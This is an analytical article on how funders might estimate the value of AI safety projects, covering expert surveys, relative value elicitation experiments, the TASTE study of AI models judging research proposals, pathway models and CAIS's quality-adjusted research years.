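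Attendees also rated whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to various risks "on the current margin", from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average rating was +0.78 for people using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent dictatorship, and −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI, the field's traditional worry. Attendees who expected artificial general intelligence by 2032 leaned towards directing more resources to misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards directing fewer.

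In the online discussion of the results, one critic pointed out that "on the margin" has at least two meanings. Some attendees may have assumed that total funding could grow, and so could vote for more of everything. Others may have assumed a fixed total, where more for one risk meant less for another. A score of −0.14 from the second group is compatible with thinking that misaligned AI deserves a great deal of money.

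The same critic objected to how attendees were chosen. The organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, then recommended memos by prominent members of the group that argued for more work on human power grabs. Attendees then said in the survey that they wanted more of this work. The critic guessed that the invited group represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and extinction-level risk.

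An organiser accepted that the effect was real but thought it was smaller than this suggested. The organiser said that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, that many people would have thought about these questions before the survey, and that many had probably answered it before reading the memos. Comparing early answers with late ones could test the last point, but the organiser did not have the full data to hand. Even if many people did answer before reading the memos, the objection about who was invited would remain.

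All four panels have some form of this problem. People concerned about AI are more likely to volunteer for a survey of AI risks, and people who think advanced AI is decades away are less likely to lead a safety organisation. The results also depend on who rates each question. In the Delphi study, experts estimated severity only for risks they knew about, but everyone chose three top concerns from the whole list. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity and eighth as a concern. O'Brien and colleagues' ranking left out 29 areas that received too few ratings, including methods for preventing concentrations of power through AI, which are close to what the summit attendees wanted most.

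A larger sample of experts from the same networks would make the average rating more precise, but it would still represent only those networks. A funder could learn more by reporting the results separately for groups that disagree, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with superforecasters and AI experts, and checking whether the same projects rank highest in each group.

### From a rating to a return

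O'Brien and colleagues' promise score resembles an expected value because it multiplies how much a solution would matter by how achievable progress is. But a level of agreement is neither an amount of harm nor a probability. Suppose an expert has the following beliefs about two areas of research.

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed if the area's problems are solved | 200 basis points | 20 basis points |
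| Chance that $10 million solves them | 5% | 20% |
| Expected reduction | 10 basis points | 4 basis points |
| Importance rating | 5 | 4 |
| Tractability rating | 2 | 4 |
| Promise score | 10 | 16 |

Area A is two and a half times as valuable as area B, but area B has the higher score, even though the expert answered honestly. Solving either area would "significantly" reduce risk, so the expert gives them a 5 and a 4, which hides a tenfold difference in how much risk they would reduce.

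The numbers assigned to the survey answers are also arbitrary. O'Brien and colleagues numbered the five answers from 1 to 5, and the top area's promise score was 4.6 times the bottom area's. If they had numbered the same answers from 0 to 4, it would have been nearly 10 times the bottom area's. Because the ratio depends on this choice, it doesn't measure how much more valuable the top area is.

Multiplying averages causes a further error. Suppose one expert rates an area 5 for both importance and tractability, and another rates it 1 for both. Each average is 3, so the promise score is 9. Multiplying each expert's ratings first gives 25 and 1, which average 13. If one expert instead gave 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, and the other gave the reverse, the promise score would still be 9, but the average of the products would be 5.

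The statements leave out some of the steps between a grant and lower risk. The importance statement assumes that someone will implement the solutions, which had only a 25% chance in the monitor example. It also concerns solving the whole problem, while the tractability statement concerns only measurable progress. Neither covers what would happen without the grant.

To get an expected value, an analyst would have to ask for the missing quantities. For an extra $10 million spent on monitoring AI agents over two years, the questions could be:

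1. How likely is it that by the end of 2028 somebody will have built a monitor that catches 90% of planted sabotage attempts, with this money and without it?
2. If such a monitor exists, how likely is it that at least five of ten named AI companies will be running it a year later?
3. If they are, by how many basis points would that lower the probability that AI causes more than a million deaths by 2035?

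An expert who answers 30% and 20%, then 25%, then 40 basis points expects $10 million to reduce the risk by (0.30 − 0.20) × 0.25 × 40 = 1 basis point. The analyst should multiply each expert's answers this way before combining the results. The summit's question about the margin could be "Would moving $10 million from technical research to policy work raise or lower the risk, and by how much?", which makes clear where the money comes from.

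The third question is the hardest, and the Delphi study came closest to addressing it because its experts estimated probabilities with and without mitigation. But the 95% confidence interval for the average risk from dangerous capabilities ran from 16.9% to 26.4%, a width of 950 basis points, while the grant in this example lowers the risk by one basis point. Asking experts to compare projects directly would avoid such small numbers and still show how many times more impact one project has than another, which a 1-to-5 rating doesn't.

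## Do experts agree on how much more one project is worth than another?

Experts often agree on which of two very different projects is worth more, but their estimates of how much more can differ by a factor of thousands. A relative value estimate is a judgement of how many times as valuable one project is as another. It doesn't require an absolute unit, so an expert can judge a monitor for AI agents to be worth ten times as much as a dataset without estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

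When projects differ in cost, a funder needs to know how much more one is worth than another, not just which is worth more. If the monitor costs $2 million and the dataset costs $100,000, the monitor is the better purchase only if it is worth more than 20 times as much.

### Making one scale from inconsistent answers

Suppose an expert compares a monitor, a new training method and a dataset, two at a time. The expert says the monitor is worth 10 times as much as the training method, the training method is worth 4 times as much as the dataset, and the monitor is worth 5 times as much as the dataset. These answers conflict, because the first two imply that the monitor is worth 40 times as much as the dataset (10 × 4), not 5.

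In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Nuño Sempere (2022) resolved such conflicts by averaging. He picked one item as the reference, followed every chain of comparisons that led steadily up or down to it, and took the geometric mean of the results. If the dataset is the reference, the monitor is worth 5 datasets by direct comparison and 40 by the chain through the training method, and the geometric mean is about 14. The results depend on which item is the reference, so the training method is worth 4 datasets if the dataset is the reference but only 1.4 if the monitor is.

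In a comment on the experiment, Ryan Carey suggested a method that avoids this problem. Multiplying ratios is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so an analyst can place each project on a logarithmic scale and choose the positions that minimize the squared errors. In the example, the chain and the direct answer differ by a factor of 8. The fit spreads this difference evenly, changing each of the three answers by a factor of 2.

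| Comparison | Expert's answer | Fitted ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor to training method | 10 | 5 |
| Training method to dataset | 4 | 2 |
| Monitor to dataset | 5 | 10 |

Jonas Moss, another commenter, has written about the statistics of these experiments. A natural statistical model for them is a regression:

log(r_ij) = β_i − β_j + ε_ij

Here r_ij is the expert's ratio of project i to project j, β_i and β_j are the logarithms of the two projects' values, and ε_ij is a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The analyst estimates σ from how much the expert's answers conflict. In the example, σ is about 0.52 in base-10 logarithms, so a typical answer is off by a factor of about 3.3. This estimate is very rough because the expert gave only one more answer than the minimum needed to link three projects.

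A small σ means that an expert is consistent, not that the expert is right. Someone who undervalues all policy work by a factor of 100 can still be perfectly consistent, and the model will not detect the error.

### Fifteen documents

Sempere, a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, ran his experiment in March 2022. He recruited six researchers from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Each spent an hour or two comparing 15 documents, which ranged from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's paper founding information theory.

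The researchers saw two documents at a time in an app and entered how many times as valuable the first was as the second. The app chose the pairs with a sorting algorithm that rules out circular rankings, such as A above B, B above C and C above A, but the ratios could still conflict. Fourteen comparisons can link 15 documents, and the algorithm can require up to 45, so the extra ones show how consistent each researcher is.

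The six experts ranked the documents fairly similarly but disagreed about how much more one was worth than another. Fin Moorhouse valued the document he ranked highest at about 130,000 times the one he ranked lowest, a range of 5.1 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Gavin Leech's range was 12.6 orders of magnitude, or about 4 trillion to one. The six ranges averaged 7.6 orders of magnitude.

Individuals also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin's chain of comparisons implied that one document was 400 times as valuable as another, but he put the ratio at 33 when he compared the two directly. Leech took particular care to be consistent and mostly was, but one ratio was either 10 or 50,000 depending on which comparisons were used to calculate it.

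In the comments, Leech defended very large ratios. He argued that a stub of a wiki article has 100,000 times fewer readers than the book *Superintelligence*, covers an issue that is 1,000 times less important, and makes 1,000 times fewer new points, for a total difference of eleven orders of magnitude. This holds only if value rises in proportion to each factor. That is doubtful for the number of points, since someone who has absorbed the first hundred may gain little from the next nine hundred. Another commenter, Hauke Hillebrandt, cited an essay arguing that charities within one field probably differ by less than a factor of five.

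Linch Zhang, one of the six, said he had very little intuition for a document's impact unless he had thought about it deeply, because most of the impact depends on whether something specific happened, such as a funder making a better decision after reading a report. Some participants were also confused about what "value" meant. More time and clearer instructions might have narrowed the ranges.

Sempere had hoped to use the group's average to build a unit of research value that others could use to forecast the value of new projects. The inconsistencies made him more sceptical. Averaging reduces random noise, but he thought this might also be a case of "garbage in, garbage out".

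### Fifty people and one unit

If the errors are mostly random, averaging over a larger group should reduce them. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked readers with experience in AI alignment, and especially in grantmaking, how they valued different goods. The survey, *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, appears to date from 2024, since a comment describes the sixth cohort of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, as the largest so far. Alexander received 61 responses and dropped 11, mostly because the respondents had failed a comprehension check.

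Alexander measured value in extra technical alignment researchers graduating from a programme like MATS, rather than in dollars, because a dollar means different things to people who manage very different sums. The list of goods included $1 million for a smart grantmaker who shared the respondent's values, so the answers could be converted into dollars. The median was $125,000 per researcher, or eight researchers per million dollars. Alexander warned that individual estimates varied widely and that the results were only a very rough starting point.

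Some of what the medians implied looked odd to readers. They implied that improving US policy on AI by "5 percentage points" was worth as much as giving a good grantmaker $8.1 million, or as 32.5 good video explainers, or as 13 technical AI academics. One reader found this extremely implausible because the US government can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies. Another calculated that one extraordinary technical researcher was worth one and two-thirds new organisations.

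Some of these exchange rates may not match anyone's opinion, because they come from dividing one median by another. Suppose three people give the following answers, in units of one researcher.

| | Policy improvement | Video explainer | Explainers per policy improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Person 2 | 60 | 10 | 6 |
| Person 3 | 600 | 1 | 600 |
| Median | 60 | 2 | 6 |

Dividing the policy improvement's median value by the explainer's makes the improvement worth 30 explainers, although two of the three people put it at 5 or 6. As with promise scores, an analyst should calculate each person's ratio first and then take the median.

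The question's wording was a separate problem. One reader thought the US government's competence at reducing extreme risks from AI was close to zero, so a 5% improvement would be tiny and 32.5 good videos could easily achieve more. They also expected any clarification of the question to change their estimates wildly. Someone then quoted the survey's definition, which seems to have used percentiles, but said it was still poorly defined. Moving policy from the 50th to the 55th percentile of what might plausibly happen is quite different from adding 5% to almost nothing. The first reader agreed that the definition was clearer and would probably still have chosen the videos, but said they hadn't thought much about it.

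Respondents may also have confused what a policy improvement is worth with what it costs. One reader defended the $8.1 million figure by noting that the best AI think tanks seem quite influential and ask for grants of $2 million to $5 million. If a grantmaker could buy a 5-point improvement for $8 million, having the money would be as valuable as having the improvement, however much good the improvement did.

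The same confusion affects the figure for researchers. A commenter familiar with MATS said that Alexander's rounded figure of $100,000 was four to five times the cost of adding one person to a cohort, which seems to make a strong case for giving MATS more money. But Alexander had asked about a typical graduate, and another commenter replied that the last person admitted would be worse than the typical one, and that other people had already paid for much of that person's preparation. The commenter familiar with MATS thought the difference in quality was small, because mentors use different criteria and rarely compete for the same applicants.

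Some evidence suggests that people answered thoughtfully. One reader who analysed the data found that support for policy work, outreach and technical research formed fairly clear clusters, which would be unlikely if people had entered numbers at random. Separating people with policy experience from those with technical experience made little difference to Alexander's results, but neither finding shows that the values are correct.

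### An hour of discussion

Sempere tried discussion instead of a larger group. *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (September 2022) describes how six researchers, four of whom had taken part in the first experiment, evaluated nine grants that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had made four years earlier. Most of the grants were between $100,000 and about $1.1 million, and the recipients included university research groups, a policy seminar series and a fellowship for students.

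This time Sempere defined the target more carefully. Participants estimated the counterfactual impact that each grant had turned out to have, so a grant to a successful project could be worth little if the project would have found the money elsewhere. Participants gave ranges, such as "grant A is 1 to 10 times as valuable as grant B", and most used two methods:

- In the pairwise app, they compared grants two at a time, as before.
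- In a "hierarchical tree", they compared each grant with a reference grant in its category, then compared the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher.

The relative values in the tree can also be converted back to absolute units. One participant guessed that a year of Christiano's work reduced existential risk by 0.03%. If that means percentage points, the reduction is three basis points, and a grant worth a third as much would reduce the risk by one basis point.

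Sempere was surprised that the same person's two 90% ranges for the same grant often did not overlap. For instance, one method might give 10 to 100 and the other 500 to 1,000. When two ranges do not overlap, at least one must miss the true value. If a person's 90% ranges are well calibrated, each method misses 10% of the time, so the ranges should fail to overlap in at most 20% of cases. If they fail to overlap more often, the person is overconfident with at least one of the methods.

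The arithmetic may have been part of the problem. Sempere combined the app's comparisons with a geometric mean, which does not work with negative values, and some of the values were negative. He also could not remember making clear whether participants should estimate a grant's actual value or its expected value. Estimates of expected value would justify a narrower range.

Participants then saw their two sets of results side by side and gave a best guess. About a month later, most of them discussed the grants for an hour and divided roughly 100 points of value among the grants. The new estimates were mostly in agreement. For one grant, the narrowest of the six ranges was 48 to 90, the widest was 0.1 to 1,000, and one extended below zero. All six include the values from 48 to 54, although the widest would overlap with almost any estimate.

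Many participants gave most of the total value to a single grant. One participant assigned 71% to Oxford University's research on the global politics of AI, 3.3 times the share of the second-highest grant. Most participants considered several other grants nearly worthless.

The group disagreed about how harmful a grant could be. Some of this disagreement may have come from the instructions, because Sempere wanted a grant with no effects to score zero but did not say so explicitly. A participant who subtracted the good the money could have done elsewhere would have given the same grant a negative score. Negative values are also awkward for any method based on ratios, because a negative number has no ordinary logarithm and "minus three times as valuable" is hard to interpret.

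The exercise took an estimated 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant, including Sempere's time. He guessed that the effective altruism community makes 300 to 1,000 grants a year, and evaluating them this way would take the equivalent of half to two full-time staff. The time need not grow much faster than the number of grants, because an organiser can divide them into groups and then compare one or two grants from each.

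Relative values also have an advantage that Sempere credits to his colleague Ozzie Gooen. If a funder decides that the future is ten times as important as it had thought, every absolute estimate changes, but the ratios between projects may stay the same. This works best when the projects reduce the same risk. Sempere came to prefer relative values for fairly small decisions. For more important ones, he preferred explicit pathway calculations, such as one he sketched for the Oxford group.

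### Shared knowledge or group pressure?

Participants may have converged because they learned the same facts. For example, if one person knew that a grant's recipient had another funder waiting, everybody who heard this would rightly lower their estimate. Or they may have converged because disagreeing with friends is uncomfortable. Sempere considered both explanations and treated the agreement as weak evidence of accuracy. He cited Aumann's agreement theorem, which shows that two rational people who start from the same beliefs and know each other's current estimates cannot go on disagreeing. Rational people would therefore converge, but people who copied each other would also converge.

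Several features of the experiment make the agreement less impressive. Sempere chose friends and colleagues whose judgement he trusted, and gave them all a briefing he had written, which included some of his own opinions. The format also changed between rounds, and he summarised the first guesses by their means and the final ones by their medians. Agreeing within an hour is also easier for people who already share most of their assumptions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, sceptics and concerned experts spent eight weeks on the risk from AI and barely changed their views.

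In the comments on the first experiment, Leech had predicted that discussion would produce more consensus, because large disagreements often come from a fact that only one person knows. He added that this would be less useful if some participants were more persuasive, compliant or high-status than others. Another commenter warned that reviewers may give more weight to each other's criticism than to praise, which would make a group too cautious. Leech suggested keeping the estimates from before the discussion and using them to allocate some of the money.

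Sempere proposed a better test, in which a separate group would estimate the same grants independently. If discussion brings out facts, the two groups' estimates should move closer together even though the groups never meet. If it only creates pressure to agree, estimates should converge within each group but not between them.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected data that allow roughly this comparison. They asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and each person revised their scores. The test is how often a researcher and the members of the other pair preferred the same proposal.

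| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement with the other pair before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. Discussion did not bring the two pairs closer together overall. Agreement rose among researchers who reported strong confidence, but that figure comes from only 76 comparisons before the discussion and 65 after it, and the set of confident judgements may have changed. These results suggest that agreement inside a discussion group, like the one Sempere saw, is poor evidence that outsiders would agree too.

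Recordings of the discussions help to explain why. Baig and colleagues attributed 17% of disagreements to one person misreading the proposal and 9% to one person not knowing about earlier work, both of which a conversation can fix. An hour of talk is less likely to settle the 23% that came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings, or the 21% that came from different views on how much importance, tractability and novelty should count.

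The low agreement is also surprising because six people produced similar rankings in Sempere's first experiment. They probably agreed because the items were so different, and included both a forum comment and one of the most influential papers of the twentieth century. The proposals in *TASTE* were much more alike, since Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, wrote them all in response to questions about short projects in empirical safety research. A funder choosing among good applications is in a situation more like the one in *TASTE*, where experts may not even agree on the order.

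### Can AI models make these judgements?

Baig and colleagues needed reference answers to measure how well AI models judge safety research. They kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

Other experienced researchers would agree with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, and the other models did about as well as guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

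Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on the same-question pairs by 17 percentage points.

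A commenter on *TASTE* pointed out that only the researchers could discuss their judgements, so the comparison between them and the models is not quite like for like. A member of the team agreed that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked to each other. Another commenter calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

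A high score would show that a model can predict what these ten researchers prefer, but not that the preferred projects do more good, since nobody carried out the projects. Experts could agree 77% of the time whether they judge projects well or no better than chance. If two experts each pick the better project 87% of the time and err independently, they agree in 0.87² + 0.13², or about 77%, of cases. A model that always picked the better project would then score 87%, losing marks only where the experts were wrong. But experts who choose no better than chance could also agree 77% of the time if they share a mistaken assumption, and the same model would then score about 50%.

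*IdeaTaste* (2026) instead scores AI models by how closely their proposals match the papers that researchers in the same field published the following year. The models often proposed the same tasks and methods as those papers, but rarely the same concrete plans. A close match also doesn't guarantee that a project does good, because a whole field can neglect an important problem. However, in a blind review, experts rated the AI proposals that matched no human paper as the weakest, which suggests that most of them were not overlooked opportunities.

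The labels in *TASTE* also don't record how much more one proposal is worth than the other. A model could get all 92 pairs right without being able to estimate whether the better proposal was worth twice as much or a thousand times as much. Because Baig and colleagues kept only the clearest preferences, even a perfect score would provide little evidence of how well the model judges close decisions, where funders most need advice.

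## How do models get from money spent to risk reduced?

A ranking of projects does not show whether even the best one is worth its cost. To find out, a funder can use a pathway model, a calculation that multiplies the steps between a grant and a reduction in risk. The models differ in detail, but most have roughly this form:

return = (baseline risk × share research can remove × project's share of that × value of the outcome) / cost

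Suppose the disaster in the monitor example has a 5% chance (500 basis points) of happening, safety research as a whole could remove a fifth of that risk, and the $2 million grant would account for 0.2% of that reduction. The grant then removes 500 × 0.2 × 0.002 = 0.2 basis points of risk, which gives the same $1,000 per death averted as before.

Forecasts of the baseline risk differ widely, but a project's effect on that risk is usually even more uncertain. Suppose a funder's 90% ranges span a factor of 10 for the baseline risk, 5 for the share of it that research can remove, and 100 for the project's share of that reduction. If the three are independent and lognormal, the variances of their logarithms add, and the project's share accounts for 73% of the total variance. Learning the baseline risk exactly would narrow the final estimate's 90% range only from a factor of about 220 to about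 130.

### Each extra year of work adds less

Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group, wrote the proposal mentioned earlier for a model of the marginal return on AI safety work. The Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* lists a grant of $119,670 for it. The proposal starts by weighing work on problems that might arrive soon against work on distant ones. Work on the nearer problems has to happen now, and researchers can better see what would help with them, while work on distant problems can wait until later, when more people will be around to do it.

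Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, quantified this. The main assumption is that nobody knows how hard the problem is. Suppose it could take anywhere from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years to solve, with equal probability for each factor of ten. Raising the total effort from 100 researcher-years to 200 then adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, and so does raising it from 1,000 to 2,000. A single extra researcher-year adds about 0.14 percentage points at 100 but only 0.014 at 1,000. Benefits therefore rise roughly with the logarithm of effort, as Cotton-Barratt also argues elsewhere, and the value of one more researcher-year is inversely proportional to the total.

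Cotton-Barratt used this to compare safety work aimed at human-level AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at it arriving in 20 to 70 years ("later"). Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied the estimates.

| Factor | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "soon" relative to "later" | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work to "soon" relative to "later" | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
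| Total work the "later" problem will get, relative to "soon" | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |

The medians multiply to 3.3, so an extra year of work on the "soon" problem would be about three times as valuable, although "soon" was much less likely. But the lowest estimates in each row multiply to 0.12, and the highest to 153. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that work attracts further work, so that 1% more effort today means 1% more at every later date. This also reversed the result, making "soon" work only 0.66 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the true ratio to lie between the two models' results and concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude. The probabilities date from 2015 and need updating, but the structure is still usable.

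The logarithm is only a starting point for people who know little about the problem. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, it was obvious that a second million dollars would not get a vaccine to billions of people, while a second hundred billion might. Funders also disagree about how fast returns fall. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy treated returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, so doubling total spending halves the value of the next dollar. For GiveWell's charities, it assumed that returns fall more slowly, with the next dollar keeping 77% of its value when spending doubles.

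Modelers can also confuse the average return with the marginal return. The first version of *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions* (Taylor, 2022) divided the field's chance of averting disaster by the number of people in it. A commenter objected that 500 people would have much more than half the chance of 1,000, and suggested that each doubling of effort might remove 5% to 10% of the risk. Taylor added a correction. Suppose the field grows from 8 people to 1,024, and each of the seven doublings removes 5% of the remaining risk. Research then removes 30% of the risk in total, but the next person to join removes about a sixth as much as the average member did.

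Cotton-Barratt and a colleague also made an interactive tool that needs only three numbers: the total risk from AI, the share of it that doubling the safety community would remove, and the size of that community. *How much does work in AI safety help the world?* introduces the tool and says its answers should be "within a few orders of magnitude of correct". One user replied that the new questions were nearly as confusing as the original one.

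### Counting research years instead of risk

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published models of programmes that train or recruit safety researchers. It avoided the hardest step, estimating how much research reduces risk, by measuring the programmes' benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at the peak of their career. The work must be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, the ability of models to resist inputs designed to fool them. CAIS weights any other kind of work up or down.

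| Weight | What counts as 1 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Type of researcher | Research scientist | Professor 10, engineer 0.1, PhD student 0.1 |
| Ability | Average machine-learning researcher | 10 for an exceptionally productive one |
| Relevance of the topic | Adversarial robustness | 10 for "trojans" (hidden behaviour planted in a model), 0 for topics of little relevance to safety |
| Productivity | Peak of the career | About 0.5 midway through a PhD |
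| Timing | Research done today | 0.8 for research done next year |
| Staying in the field | Certain to stay | Falls as the years pass |

CAIS multiplies the weights for each moment of a participant's career, adds up the results over 60 years, and subtracts what the same person would have produced without the programme. For comparison, it models paying a scientist $500,000 to study trojans for a year instead of something irrelevant to safety. If the scientist's ability and the research's relevance are both weighted at 10, the year would produce 100 QARYs. Deductions for timing and productivity reduce that to 84, or about 170 QARYs per $1 million.

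| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (scholarship and ten-day course for school students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Competition to detect trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
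| Workshop at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The social event looks about 6,000 times as cost-effective as the Atlas Fellowship. On these figures, it also did more good than hiring the exceptional scientist for a year, at about a hundredth of the cost. For that to be true, the event must have redirected a substantial amount of research, and CAIS had to estimate how much. A funder also couldn't have spent $1 million at that rate and received 29,000 research years, because only about 1,100 people worked in AI safety in 2025 and the conference has room for a few such events at most.

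CAIS called its inputs first-pass guesses and published them partly so that others could replace them. Atlas's main organisers were too busy to discuss the programme's figures with CAIS. The model also leaves out Atlas's aims other than safety research. But the summer course near the bottom of the ranking was CAIS's own, so the ranking was not simply self-serving.

Relevance was probably the most contentious weight. CAIS found that switching between two plausible views about which topics matter could change a programme's estimated impact by a factor of 1,000. Varying labour costs, fixed costs or students' job prospects rarely changed it by as much as a factor of three. The unit gives no value to work by politicians or lobbyists, so a programme that persuaded a government to require monitors on AI agents would score zero.

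Converting QARYs into basis points requires a further assumption about how much research reduces risk. Suppose the field has produced 10,000 QARYs so far, the risk is 5%, and another 10,000 QARYs would remove a twentieth of that risk. With logarithmic returns, the next QARY removes about 0.0036 basis points, and spending $1 million on the exceptional scientist removes about 0.6. If doubling the field's work would remove only a hundredth of the risk, the same $1 million removes about 0.12 basis points. CAIS preferred to stop at research years because it can get evidence on how many students become researchers, but not on how much risk a research year removes.

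### Is research worth more now or later?

The timing weight has a large effect. CAIS assumed that a year of research loses 20% of its value for every year it is delayed. A research year delayed by eight years, roughly the time a third-year undergraduate needs to finish a PhD, is therefore worth about a sixth as much as one today (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17).

CAIS discounted later research because young research fields often grow exponentially. If interpretability had started a year earlier, the field might now be 20% bigger, so early work has an especially large effect. CAIS thought even a 30% discount was plausible. Others expect the most useful safety work to require more advanced models than exist today. Someone who thinks research gains 20% in value with each year of delay would consider a year of research today only as valuable as 0.23 of a year of research done eight years from now.

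Suppose two programmes cost the same. A competition produces 10 research years now, and a scholarship produces 20 in eight years. With CAIS's discount, the scholarship is worth 3.4 of today's research years, less than the competition's 10. Reversing the discount raises the scholarship's value to 86.

The same thing happens in the full model. At a 20% discount rate, the conference events are far ahead of every student programme. At very low rates, including negative ones, undergraduate stipends overtake everything else. The student group is the best student programme at very high rates, because it includes PhD students who will produce research soon, but it ties for last at very low ones. A survey of past participants could not settle the ranking, because the disagreement is about when safety research will be most useful.

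### What is a research year when AI does part of the work?

A QARY counts hours of human labour, which no longer track research output as closely as they did in 2023. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that the company's AI agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. According to an earlier OpenAI count, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in mid-August. By October, it was using 5.7 agent-days per researcher per calendar day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

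Researchers' own answers suggest that agents multiply their output by much less than the four or more we would get by adding agent-days to human days. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If six people with agents are as good as ten without, a research year with agents is worth about 1.7 years without them. This is one company's survey about its own products, and it mostly concerns research that makes AI more capable, so the multiplier for safety research could be quite different.

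Agents also help more with some tasks than others. They succeed at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write the software that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that they still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, though some said they had developed ideas with an agent for its November successor.

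Suppose a researcher used to spend 60% of the year writing code and running experiments, and 40% choosing questions and interpreting results. Even if AI agents did all the coding and experiments instantly, the researcher would get only 2.5 times as much done. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck. For a funder, this makes researchers' ability and choice of topic more important relative to the hours they work. A programme that trains competent programmers has probably lost value since 2023, while one that improves researchers' judgement may have gained value.

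The cost of a research year has changed as well. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, more than the $500,000 CAIS allowed for a scientist's year. If a safety team can't afford this, its QARYs may overstate how much it gets from each person.

Better agents also weaken the case for CAIS's 20% discount. If each researcher's output grows by 25% a year, the growth cancels the discount exactly (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), and a research year in 2034 is worth as much as one today. But the same agents speed up work on more powerful AI, which leaves less time for safety research to be useful. Nobody has good estimates of either effect.

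### The GovAI estimate, recalculated

Governance research is credited with few QARYs, but a pathway model can value it directly. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere built such a model for GovAI, an Oxford group. One participant had assigned 71% of the total value to GovAI's grant. Sempere offered the model's numbers as a very quick illustration of the method. In the model, GovAI would matter if Google DeepMind, based in London, built AGI before 2030, because GovAI's Allan Dafoe had gone to work there on long-term strategy and governance.

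Sempere gave a single number for each step, then replaced it with a 90% range. The last two columns below are recalculated from his ranges, treating them as lognormal and cutting them off at 100%, as he did.

| Step | Single number | 90% range | Mean of the range | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AGI before 2030 | 12% | 1% to 30% | 9% | 33% |
| If so, it happens in Britain | 30% | 10% to 50% | 25% | 7% |
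| If so, DeepMind builds it | 90% | 80% to 100% | 89% | Under 1% |
| GovAI's effect on the chance that it goes well | 5 points | 0.1 to 10 points | 2.6 points | 60% |
| Result | 16.2 basis points | | 5.2 basis points | |

Neither result matches what Sempere published. He gave 8.1 basis points for the single numbers, exactly half of 16.2, probably because he also multiplied by the 50% initial chance he had listed for AGI going well. That would be a mistake, because the 5 points are already the difference between a 50% chance and a 55% one. He gave 52 basis points for the ranges, ten times the recalculated mean, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. He therefore believed that using ranges had raised his estimate about sixfold, when it had cut it to a third.

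The estimates also vary widely, with a mean of 5.2, a median of about 1 basis point, and a 90% range of roughly 0.06 to 20. Most of this variation comes from GovAI's effect on the outcome, which Sempere estimated mainly from Dafoe's job title. He called this method crude and could imagine better estimates ranging from below 0.5 points to above 5.

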